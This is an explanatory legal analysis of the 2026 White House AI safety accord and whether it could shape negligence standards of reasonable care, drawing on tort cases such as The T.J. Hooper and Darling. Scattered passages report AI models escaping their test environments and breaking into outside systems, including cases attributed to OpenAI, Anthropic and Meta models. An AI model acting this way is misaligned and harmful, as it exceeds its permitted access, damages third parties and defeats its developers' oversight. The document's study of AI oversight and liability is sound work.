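# The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and Reasonable Care for AI Developers

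## What the White House accord says and what negligence law asks

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary document on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump and leaders of six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to put internal controls on their most capable models, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and to have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. No agency enforces the accord, and ignoring it breaks no law.

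People harmed by an AI system can still sue its developer, and many of their claims will rest on negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. No one can enforce the promise made in the accord, but the lawyer Peter Schildkraut argued in the legal news service Law360 in October 2026 that the accord could shape what courts treat as reasonable care. Whether he is right depends on the accord's wording and on what a negligence plaintiff has to prove.

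### The signing and the name

The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories. Four are chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Elon Musk signed as founder of xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company instead of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Trump also signed the document and posted it on his social network, Truth Social, late the same day.

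Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted one page of text and one of signatures in the accord. It has a second title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which some commentators prefer, including Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Londono regards the accord as mostly a positive step towards self-regulation.

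In the accord, "Super Intelligence" means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, although AI researchers usually reserve the term for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. On the day of the signing, Trump also issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

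The law firm Wiley Rein explained the order's limits in an alert of 2 October 2026, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*. For now, the new term covers whatever the existing federal statute defines as AI, and earlier statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. Wiley Rein saw a risk that federal terms will diverge from those in state laws and industry standards, which could cause some confusion for anyone comparing those texts with the accord. Otherwise, the renaming matters little to a court, because the order deals with terminology and gives the accord no legal force, and the accord's own measures apply to "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose models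 of the day.

### The four layers

The longest quotations from the accord appear in a dispatch by the Indian news agency ANI, which two outlets ran. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) has the fuller version. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) puts the accord's own words in quotation marks, which separates them from ANI's paraphrase.

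The signatories began from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They then described what they called four layers of controls and audits.

The first layer is internal controls. Companies are to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", where alignment means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so it starts before a model reaches customers. The text introduces cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats with the word "like", so they are examples of areas to watch rather than a complete list. Companies are also to "ensure" that none of their models will "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this wording with a series of 2026 incidents in which AI models from three of the signatories reached outside their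 test environments.

"Ensure" is a surprisingly strong verb for a voluntary document. A company can monitor well or badly, but it has ensured that a model never breaks into another system only if no break-in happens. Negligence law ordinarily requires reasonable care, not guaranteed results, so a plaintiff who relied on this sentence would have to prove more than that a break-in occurred.

The risks named in the accord do not include harms from ordinary conversation with a chatbot, such as dangerous advice. At least one signatory expects lawsuits over such harms. Duball notes that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" around its chatbots. A plaintiff in such a lawsuit would have to argue from the accord's general language on capabilities and alignment, which would be a weaker argument than one based on a named risk.

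The second layer is an internal team that checks the controls. Each company is to "empower" this team to make sure that controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reads the passage as a call for a dedicated team to manage the controls. The wording fits better with a team that tests them, particularly since the accord elsewhere refers separately to "the teams operating the controls". Banks and many other large companies divide the work this way, with one group running a process and internal auditors examining it. The accord leaves open whether members of the testing team may also build the models, and whether they can delay a release.

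For the third layer, companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". If a company designs a weak control and it works as designed, the auditor can correctly report that it operates as intended without considering whether it was good enough or whether the model was safe to release. A company could still commission a more searching review. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's work with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and presents the accord as support for similar steps elsewhere. The accord's language would also fit an audit with far less access.

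The fourth layer is an "independent committee of the board of directors", which is to oversee the people who run the controls, receive reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. Of the four measures, this one may leave the clearest record for a later lawsuit, because reports to directors tend to be written and dated. The accord does not define "independent", though stock exchanges define independence in some detail for the audit committees of listed companies.

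### A promise or a recommendation

Press accounts differ on whether the companies stated that they "will" take these measures or that developers "should". ANI wrote that companies "must" act and that the document "mandates" the layers, but those verbs are ANI's own. Mascellino used "should", and Deutscher called the layers best practices and recommendations. Rugaber and colleagues wrote that the companies "would" implement them, which is how a reporter describes a promise. But Amodei, some weeks after signing the accord, used "advocated" to describe what it did.

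The document's closing sentence is the best evidence that it makes a promise. In it, the signatories wrote that they considered the measures critical whether or not any law required them, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The layers are probably best read as describing what a developer of frontier models should do, and the closing sentence as committing six named companies to doing it. The description could be legally relevant to the conduct of any developer, including one that never signed, while the commitment is mainly relevant to the companies that made it.

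Much of what a lawyer would look for in a binding instrument is absent:

- The accord names nobody to enforce it and sets no penalty for a company that falls short.
- It has no deadlines. A signatory without an external auditor in December 2026 can answer that it is still choosing one.
- It contains no test of an auditor's competence or independence, and no minimum frequency for audits.
- None of the four layers obliges a company to publish what its auditor finds.

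These gaps appear intentional. Basu (2026) called the pact "deliberately light-touch" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Duball found no announced mechanism for upholding the commitments. The gaps limit the accord's use as a measure of reasonable care. "Robust internal controls" could describe a very good programme or a mediocre one, and a jury would need guidance from outside the accord to tell which.

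Some of that help might come from the signatories' later work. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices as model capabilities advance, and detailed standards could define "robust" and "independent" more precisely than the accord does. They could draw on existing work, such as a framework for AI safety audits that, according to Deutscher, the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies. The signatories also allowed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. They proposed no bill or date, and their statement does not change the law unless a legislature or an agency acts on it.

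### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". In saying so, he more or less conceded that it is not legally binding, since US courts do not enforce a promise merely because keeping it would be right. He also compared the document to a constitution and called it "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report. He did not make clear whom it would protect.

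*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson calling the accord a "statement of principles", voluntary on the industry's part, that "sets forth expectations". The mention of expectations is relevant to negligence law, which concerns how carefully other people are entitled to expect a company to behave. However, Johnson's description has no legal authority, and he did not suggest that he had lawsuits in mind.

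Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would name someone in the coming days to oversee the agreement. Reports from 29 and 30 September describe the committee and the overseer as plans and name no one for either. Neither is among the accord's four layers, so any power to compel a signatory would have to come from some other law.

### Tort law and the Restatements

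Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, was among the accord's critics. Rugaber and colleagues quote his view that reducing the harms of AI takes "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the current race dynamics between developers. Pascal was contrasting liability with self-policing, but tort law may turn out to connect the two.

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury, even if the two had no contract. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made most of it, case by case, over about two centuries. State legislatures have changed parts of it (many cap certain damages, for instance). Federal courts usually apply state law to ordinary negligence claims, so a developer with users throughout the country faces some fifty versions of the same basic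 rules. California's version is likely to come up often because most of the signatories have their headquarters there. Since 1872, California's Civil Code has made people responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of "ordinary care or skill".

Lawyers who need an overview of so many bodies of case law turn to the Restatements, which are written by the American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, practitioners and law professors founded in 1923. Each Restatement sets out rules in a sentence or two, followed by comments, worked illustrations and notes on the decided cases. A Restatement is not a statute, and its rules bind no court until that court adopts them. But judges cite the Restatements constantly, and state supreme courts have adopted many individual sections as state law. Courts now use two Restatements for torts, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the institute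 published between 1965 and 1979, and the *Restatement (Third)*, which it has issued in separate parts since 1998. States vary in which they follow, and on some points they follow neither.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements, and the plaintiff must prove that the facts behind each are more likely true than not. Suppose, for example, that a company is testing an AI agent (a model that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself), that the agent breaks into a hospital's network and disables some equipment, and that a patient is injured as a result.

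1. Duty. The company must have owed the patient a legal duty of care. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes one, and the judge decides whether an exception applies. Courts are much more reluctant to find a duty where the loss is purely financial or emotional. That will matter for AI, since many failures of software cost people money without injuring anybody.
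2. Breach. The company must have failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by leaving the test environment open to the internet.
3. Causation. The patient must show that the injury would not have happened without that failure. It is not enough that the agent caused it. The injury must also be the kind of harm that made the conduct risky in the first place, a limit that lawyers call proximate cause or scope of liability.
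4. Damage. The patient must have suffered actual harm. A company that skips its external audit injures nobody by that fact alone, and a person who is merely worried about an unaudited model has no negligence claim.

Plaintiffs often plead product liability in the same complaint as negligence. Product liability depends more on the condition of the product than on the conduct of its maker. The plaintiff must show a defect, such as a design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, but under strict liability need not show that the maker was careless. US courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product.

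### Reasonable care

Reasonable care is the care that a reasonable person or company would take in the same circumstances. The traditional illustration of this objective test is the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). A farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages, was warned repeatedly that it might catch fire, and replied that he would chance it. The stack caught fire and burned the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. The court held that this was no defence, because a rule that varied with each person's judgement could not serve as a standard. Likewise, an AI company's sincere belief in its safety programme would be no defence if the programme was not careful enough.

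"The same circumstances" include what the defendant knew. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a court may take account of skills or knowledge beyond the ordinary. A developer with its own evidence that a model tends to break out of test environments therefore has to act on that evidence, even if an outsider could not have guessed that tendency. The test also applies as of the time of the conduct, when a precaution that looks obvious after an accident may not have been obvious.

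The *Restatement (Third)* lists three primary factors for deciding whether conduct fell short: how likely harm was, how severe it would foreseeably be, and how burdensome it would have been to reduce the risk. Judge Learned Hand put the same idea as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss, then a defendant who leaves the precaution out is negligent when

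*B* < *P* × *L*.

Since most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, economists usually read *P* as the reduction in probability that the precaution would bring. Suppose that better isolation of a test environment costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million, so omitting the precaution looks careless. If the chance falls only from 0.2% to 0.1%, the expected saving is $500,000 and the omission looks reasonable. This calculation is hard to apply to frontier models because nobody can estimate *P* with much confidence, and estimates of *L* range from trivial sums to catastrophe.

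In practice, jurors rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually leave breach to the jury, deciding it themselves only where reasonable jurors could not disagree, and they typically instruct jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. Most jurors drive, so they can answer that fairly well for a driver who ran a red light, but very few have any experience containing a model that can break into other people's computers. Both sides will therefore have to present evidence of what a careful developer does, and a one-page list of measures signed by six industry leaders is obvious evidence for a plaintiff's lawyer to offer.

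## How a nonbinding accord can count in court

Peter Schildkraut is senior counsel at the law firm Arnold & Porter, and most of his clients are companies. According to the firm, he co-led its technology, media and telecommunications team from 2019 to 2025 and has advised a generative AI developer on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. He also helped the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz comment on a Federal Trade Commission proposal about AI providers whose tools scammers use to impersonate people.

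The title of his Law360 article, *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care*, goes further than the claim that jurors might see the accord, because a document can come up in a negligence case without reshaping anything. The title's claim is somewhat more persuasive coming from a lawyer who advises the likely defendants than from a plaintiffs' lawyer, although law firms also find work by warning companies about new risks.

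In December 2025, before the accord existed, the Trump administration was drafting an executive order that would direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI regulations. Schildkraut told Bloomberg Law that companies should not assume the order would shield them from liability, and that "conduct now can be investigated later once the political winds shift", according to Arnold & Porter's *Peter Schildkraut Comments on Corporate AI Liability Risks in Bloomberg Law* (2025). The same caution applies to the accord, because a lawsuit over a model released in 2026 may take years to reach a jury, and by then another president may be in office.

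### The argument step by step

The general case for giving the accord some weight in court relies on ordinary tort law. It runs as follows:

1. In a negligence case, the court asks what a reasonable developer would have done in the defendant's circumstances.
2. Courts accept industry practice and published standards as evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done.
3. The accord records practices that leading developers endorse.
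4. So a jury may hear about the accord and give it whatever weight the jurors think it deserves.

The first premise is the rule from *Vaughan v. Menlove*, applied to a new kind of defendant. Many courts have recently applied negligence law to claims about apps and algorithms, although the law on internet services is still unsettled. A developer might dispute that it owed the plaintiff a duty, or might blame another company. According to an article in Corporate Compliance Insights, a publication for compliance staff, the analysis depends on the relationship between the parties, how much control each defendant had, and the context of the conduct. These questions often involve several companies and the contracts between them, which makes it hard for any one defendant to narrow the case early. For example, if a business gave an AI agent access to its customers' records and the agent leaked them,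 both the business and the model's developer may have to explain what they did, but the accord covers only what the developer should have done.

The Illinois Supreme Court's 1965 decision in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* illustrates the second premise well. A college football player broke his leg, and a doctor at the hospital put it in a plaster cast. The player's toes swelled and turned dark, the staff did not respond adequately, and surgeons eventually amputated the leg below the knee. At trial, his lawyers introduced the state's licensing regulations, the hospital's bylaws and a private body's accreditation standards. The hospital argued that the jury should judge it only by the usual practice of hospitals in the area.

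The court allowed all three kinds of document as evidence. It reasoned that they helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital knew or should have known, much as evidence of custom would. It added that this evidence "did not conclusively determine the standard of care". The accreditation standards are the closest parallel to the accord, because no law obliged the hospital to follow them. But they were much more detailed than the accord, and hospitals had used them for years.

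Courts may be particularly open to such material in AI cases because they have little else to use. According to the article in Corporate Compliance Insights, AI has no single authoritative federal standard of care, so courts are likely to assemble one from a patchwork of sources. The accord would be one of them, probably alongside technical standards, expert testimony, state statutes on frontier models and the developer's own policies. If Congress passed a detailed federal standard, the accord would matter much less.

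The third premise is the least secure. A company's leader can sign the accord to approve of the four layers before the company has put them in place, and whether approval without practice can count as custom is a separate, disputed question. The signatories' own remarks could also weaken the premise. Rugaber and colleagues quote Amodei telling reporters on the day of the signing that "the mechanism, how we address those risks is still under discussion". A defence lawyer could argue from this that the accord was an early proposal in a continuing debate rather than a description of settled good practice. The plaintiff could answer that the need for controls and outside checks was settled and only the details remained open.

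### Getting the document before a jury

The fourth step depends on a trial judge, because jurors see only the evidence that the judge admits. The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in federal court, and most states have similar rules. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. This standard is easy to meet, and the accord would probably meet it in a case about a missing safety check on a frontier model.

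Hearsay is a more technical obstacle. Courts ordinarily exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove that the statements are true, and many courts once excluded private safety codes altogether for that reason. A signatory would have trouble raising this objection, since the rules allow a party's own statements as evidence against it. If the developer never signed, the plaintiff would more likely use an expert witness, who may rely on the kinds of material that others in the field reasonably use. The plaintiff could also offer the accord only to show that the developer had heard of these precautions.

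Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. A developer would have a reasonable argument for excluding the accord, because it carries the president's signature and an official-sounding title, and some jurors might take it for a law that the company had broken. Many judges would instead admit the document and instruct the jury that it has no legal force.

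The accord is weak evidence about conduct before it was signed, including the earlier incidents in which models reached outside their test environments, because reasonable care depends on the time of the conduct. A plaintiff also ordinarily could not prove carelessness by showing that a company hired its first outside auditor after an accident. Rule 407 excludes evidence of later safety improvements for that purpose, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them.

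### What "nonbinding" rules out

Much of the criticism of the accord concerned enforcement. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), a typical example, criticizes the pact for carrying no penalties and leaving the policing to the companies. This is correct as a description of what regulators can do under the accord.

The accord's status also rules out negligence per se, the doctrine under which breaking certain safety laws counts as breach without further proof. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the doctrine applies when a defendant violates, without an excuse, a statute designed to prevent the type of accident that happened, and the victim belongs to the group the statute protects. Under California's version, in its Evidence Code, violating a statute, ordinance or regulation of a public entity creates a presumption of carelessness that the defendant can try to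 rebut. The accord is none of these, even though the president signed it.

A contract claim would very probably fail too. The companies made promises in the same document, and mutual promises can form a contract, but a court would ask whether the parties intended legal consequences. Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding" suggests that they did not. The terms may also be too vague for a court to enforce. An injured member of the public would face a further difficulty, because outsiders can sue on a contract only if the parties intended it to benefit them. The accord's general concern for safety is unlikely to show that intent.

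A plaintiff could still use the accord as evidence. The plaintiff would sue over an injury, under a duty of care that existed before the accord, and would cite the accord only to help show what that duty required. Similarly, the player in *Darling* did not have to prove that the accreditation standards bound the hospital.

The administration behind the accord also seems comfortable with using lawsuits to make AI companies more careful. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described the administration's embrace of legal liability to enforce AI safety and expected conflicts over who would have to pay. Lawsuits would then supply some of the enforcement that the accord lacks, but unevenly, since a court can award damages only after someone has been hurt and has sued.

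### A rule that decides breach and evidence that a jury may reject

The New York case *Martin v. Herzog* (1920) shows why it matters whether jurors must treat a standard as a binding rule or may weigh it as evidence. A man driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute died in a collision with a car. The trial judge told the jurors they could treat the missing lights as some evidence of the driver's own negligence, which left them free to find him not negligent, and they found for his widow. New York's highest court held that this instruction was wrong. Driving without lights was negligence unless the driver had an excuse, and the jurors had no power to relax a duty the legislature had imposed. The only question left was whether the missing lights had contributed to the collision.

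The instruction rejected for a statute would be roughly right for the accord. Suppose the company whose AI agent broke into a hospital's network had never used an outside auditor. If a state statute required an audit to prevent such injuries, the judge would tell the jurors that an unexcused failure to get one was a breach. If only the accord called for an audit, the judge would tell them they could consider the accord along with everything else. The company's head of security might then testify that her own team had tested the agent more severely than any available auditor would have. Jurors who believed her could find that the company had taken reasonable care. Under either instruction, the patient would have to prove that an audit would have prevented the injury.

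Evidence that a jury might reject can still help a plaintiff, mainly because few civil cases reach a verdict. Before trial, a developer will usually ask the judge to dismiss the claim on the ground that no reasonable juror could find a breach. A document in which six industry leaders called outside audits critical makes that request harder to grant. If the judge refuses, the developer faces the expense and publicity of a trial, and the plaintiff can expect a better settlement offer. The accord would rarely be enough alone, since in a technical case the plaintiff will generally need an expert to explain what the company should have done and why.

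### Earlier warnings about voluntary frameworks

Before the accord, lawyers had raised the same possibility about other voluntary arrangements for AI. The law firm McDermott advised clients on a federal executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for early access to frontier models. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, which the firm considered significant for developers worried about regulation. But the firm still told companies to watch how the voluntary frameworks worked in practice, because of a "risk of eventual evolution into a standard of care". The word "eventual" seems apt, because a new framework is only a proposal, and it becomes better evidence of reasonable care as more developers follow it and find that they can afford to.

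Whether a voluntary text can affect liability also depends on the country. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on systemic risks in frontier AI development, notes that definitions of "duty of care" vary by jurisdiction. It cites the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, abandoned in early 2025, which defined a duty of care as a required standard of conduct "set by national or Union law". Under that wording, a claimant could not rely on a pledge by companies alone and would first have to find a standard in the law. National courts might still have used industry standards to interpret a general duty. A US jury can use such a pledge more directly, because it decides for itself what reasonable care required and may consider nonlegal documents in doing so.

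More recent advice has treated voluntary commitments in general as having legal consequences. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert of 17 November, predicted more congressional oversight after large Democratic gains in the midterm elections. It recommended that companies think carefully before making voluntary commitments and check that any commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice concerns investigations more than negligence, but the two overlap. If a developer tells a Senate committee that outside audits are essential and later tells a jury that they are optional, the plaintiff's lawyer can use the first statement to challenge the second.

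### How much a jury could learn from it

No court appears to have ruled on the accord, which was signed about ten weeks ago, so any prediction about its effect relies on analogy with cases like *Darling*. Such analogies are fairly reliable for predicting whether jurors may see a document, but much less so for predicting how much weight they will give it.

The more serious doubt is whether terms as loose as "robust" can help a jury. Londono wrote that the accord leaves other questions in the governance of frontier AI unanswered, and a jury would have to answer several of them. Suppose a developer ran two weeks of security tests and the plaintiff argues that it needed six. Both sides can call their figure robust. A building code would settle a similar argument about a staircase because it specifies the height of the handrail. The accord is more useful where a developer left out a whole layer,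 since jurors do not need a definition of "independent" to see that a company had no outside auditor. Large developers all do some safety work, so most disputes with them will probably concern its quality.

Even if the accord were precise, a developer could put all four layers in place and run them well, and its agent might still injure someone. The accord would then tend to show that the developer was careful, and the injured person could recover only under a theory other than negligence. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne argued that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties, AI companies and the users of agents must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework for harm by agents that go rogue.

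These doubts count more against the word "reshape" than against the claim that a jury may hear about the accord. A jury's verdict binds only the parties to the case and sets no precedent, so if one jury decides that a company was careless to skip an external audit, the next can decide the opposite on similar facts. For the accord to change the standard itself, an appeal court would have to hold that reasonable care requires something like the four layers, and judges have been wary of fixing such rules since one about railway crossings worked badly. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was coming had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, the Supreme Court pointed out that getting out could be useless or dangerous, limited the earlier decision and left the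 question to the jury.

A court that took the same approach to AI would be slow to require external audits, especially while methods of testing models are changing quickly. The standard of care could still shift gradually without such a ruling. If plaintiffs' experts regularly cite the four layers, and insurers and company lawyers begin to ask for them, more developers will adopt them, and a developer without them will find its choice harder to defend.

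## Whether the accord is evidence of industry custom

In negligence law, custom is what an industry usually does. Plaintiffs offer it to show that a defendant took less care than others in the same business, and defendants offer it to show that they took as much. Courts also admit private safety standards, which set out what an industry should do. A plaintiff could offer the accord as either. To use it as evidence of custom, the plaintiff must show that developers actually have the four layers. To use it as a private standard, the plaintiff must show that it was written by people who knew the field and that it applies to the defendant and the risk at issue.

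### The tugs without radios

The leading American case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges north from Norfolk, Virginia, when an easterly gale caught them off New Jersey. Two barges sank with their cargo. A radio station at Arlington, Virginia, broadcast weather forecasts twice a day and had predicted strengthening winds. Four other tows on the same route took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and masters of those tows testified that they had heard the forecast or its substance. The owner of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had supplied no radios, and the masters' own sets were out of order.

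The owners of the coal and the barges sued. The trial judge, who sat without a jury because this was an admiralty case, held that the tugs were unseaworthy without a means of receiving the forecasts. He also found that almost all coastal tugs had radios, so in his view the company had not followed the custom of its own trade. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, disagreed about the custom. On his reading of the evidence, only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios and the others relied on their crews, so the company had broken no general custom.

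Hand held the company liable all the same. A suitable radio set cost little, worked fairly reliably if maintained, and greatly protected the barges. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually what most people in a trade do, but a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new device, so courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Where some companies had thought a device necessary, he wrote, "at least we may say that they were right, and the others too slack".

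A plaintiff suing an AI developer could point out that Hand needed only one towing line's example to find that supplying radios was practical, while six companies have endorsed external audits. But the facts of that case clearly showed the benefit of a radio, because tugs that heard the forecast took shelter. Nobody has comparable evidence that an external audit of a developer's controls prevents accidents.

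Bringing in outsiders can create a risk. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems. An outside firm, Irregular, had misconfigured the test. The incident is weak evidence against audits, because running such a test differs from auditing controls, but a developer could cite it to argue that careful companies may disagree about how much access to give outsiders.

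### The landlord and the shower door

In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a custom did exist and the landlord had not followed it. Vincent Trimarco, a tenant in New York, was getting out of the bath in 1976 when the glass door shattered and cut him badly. The door was made of ordinary glass that looked like safety glass. His expert testified that shatterproof glazing had been coming into common use since the early 1950s. The landlord's own managing agent admitted that, since at least 1965, landlords installing new shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass. The jury found for Trimarco, but an intermediate court overturned the verdict because nobody had warned the landlord about the door.

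New York's highest court held that the evidence of custom was enough to take the case to a jury. It reasoned that a common practice reflects the experience of many people and shows that a precaution is workable. The practice did not have to be universal. It only had to be fairly well defined in the same business, so that the landlord either knew of it or was careless not to know.

However, the court required jurors to find the custom reasonable before using it as the test of negligence. The landlord could therefore argue, for example, that landlords should not have to replace old doors that no tenant had complained about.

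The court set aside Trimarco's verdict and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had let the jurors consider state statutes on safety glass that covered only later installations. The court thought these statutes might have influenced the jurors. A judge deciding how to present the accord might consider that ruling. The accord is not a statute, and even a statute can mislead a jury if it does not govern the defendant's conduct.

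### The general rule and its limits

The two main Restatements agree with these cases. Under section 295A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the customs of the community, or of others in like circumstances, are a factor in deciding negligence, but they do not control where a reasonable person would not follow them. Under section 13 of the *Restatement (Third)*, following a custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent, and departing from one "in a way that increases risk" is evidence of negligence, but neither compels a finding.

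The words about risk would matter in a case about the accord. A developer that replaced the external auditor with a stronger internal team would be departing from the four layers, but this would count against the developer only if the plaintiff could show that the change made an accident more likely.

A defendant also cannot exclude evidence of custom by showing that it met a legal minimum. *Industry Standards As a Source Of Liability*, a paper from the law firm Crowell & Moring written by Biddle, Green and colleagues in about 2002, cites *Duncan v. Corbetta* (1991). In that case, a New York court held that an expert should have been allowed to testify that builders commonly used pressure-treated lumber for outdoor stairs, even though the building code permitted untreated wood. By the same reasoning, a developer that met every requirement of a state law on frontier models could still face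 evidence that its rivals do more.

Medicine is the main exception to this. In most states, the customary practice of doctors in the same field largely defines the care a doctor owes a patient, and jurors may not substitute their own standard. If courts treated AI developers like doctors, a custom among the leading companies would nearly settle a case. Courts probably will not do so, because they have mostly refused to recognise a tort of computer malpractice, and no licensing body or settled training exists for people who build frontier models.

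How far jurors should trust a custom may also depend on who was hurt. Customers can insist on safety or take their business elsewhere, so customs that protect customers tend to reflect what safety is worth to them. Strangers have no such bargaining power. When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, for example, the patients did not choose the agent's developer and could not have paid for a safer agent. A custom that arose only from dealings between developers and their customers might therefore be too lax for cases like theirs. The accord is somewhat better in this respect because it addresses models that break into other people's systems, and the people harmed by such break-ins are mostly strangers.

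### What courts have done with technical standards

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026, *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*) examines how courts apply these rules in disputes about technology. It sorts a sample of reported decisions, on subjects from railways and cars to medical devices and digital platforms, by legal theory and by what a party offered the standard to prove. It also considers who wrote each standard, whom it addressed, when it appeared and how experts used it.

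The main finding is that compliance with a standard was "almost never conclusive" in court, and noncompliance was rarely enough by itself to decide a case. This held across different technologies, so it is more useful for predicting AI cases than a pattern from one industry would be.

Hurwitz and Lu describe the number of reported cases on standards as relatively small, and say that a later version should include unreported ones. Reported decisions also leave out most cases that settle. A company that had plainly ignored a well-known standard would have had good reason to settle early, and its case would be missing from the survey. The finding is therefore better evidence of how judges reason about standards than of how much money standards cost defendants.

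In negligence cases, the survey distinguishes several uses of a standard, and three of them suit the accord to different degrees.

- Reasonableness. A party may offer a standard as a benchmark for what a careful company would have done. This use depends most on the quality of the standard, because jurors have to compare the defendant's conduct with it.
- Feasibility. A standard can show that a precaution was possible. If several developers already have external auditors, a defendant will struggle to argue that no auditor could do the work. A signature alone proves less, since it shows only that a company's leader expected the measure to be practical.
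- Knowledge. A dated standard can show what people in the field knew at the time. The accord is strong evidence here, whether or not anyone has carried it out. Its publication was national news, so a frontier developer could hardly claim in 2027 that it had never heard of independent checks on safety controls.

Hurwitz and Lu conclude that a standard's effect also depends on whether it applies to the defendant and the risk, whether it reflects what people knew when the defendant acted, and whether a reliable expert presents it. They were surprised by how often courts treated standards as a problem of evidence. The parties argued less about whether a standard defined reasonable care than about whether it would help or mislead the jury.

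Hurwitz and Lu stress that AI standards are arriving before engineers have settled on methods and before accidents have revealed what goes wrong. Standards usually gain legal importance after both have happened, as a technology matures, though Hurwitz and Lu call this an intuition that needs further research. They expect courts to use AI standards mainly to support expert testimony and arguments about feasibility, and think courts are unlikely to treat them as fixing the duty of care. Their prediction is another reason to doubt the word "reshape" in Schildkraut's title, at least for now.

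### Practice behind the four layers

A plaintiff who offers the accord as evidence of custom will have to show what developers actually do. Deutscher reported that the six companies had already implemented several of the accord's practices when they signed. The public record supports that report much more strongly for some layers than for others.

There is a good case that internal controls are customary in the industry. By the end of 2025, all six companies had published some account of how they assess their models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both date from 2023, Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, and Meta, Nvidia and xAI followed. Since January 2026, California has also required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

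These documents differ greatly in detail, and the controls a developer has may not work. Deutscher noted that an OpenAI model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and then breached the AI company Hugging Face. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into outside systems without permission. A plaintiff could prove that leading developers try to contain their models during tests, but not that they customarily succeed.

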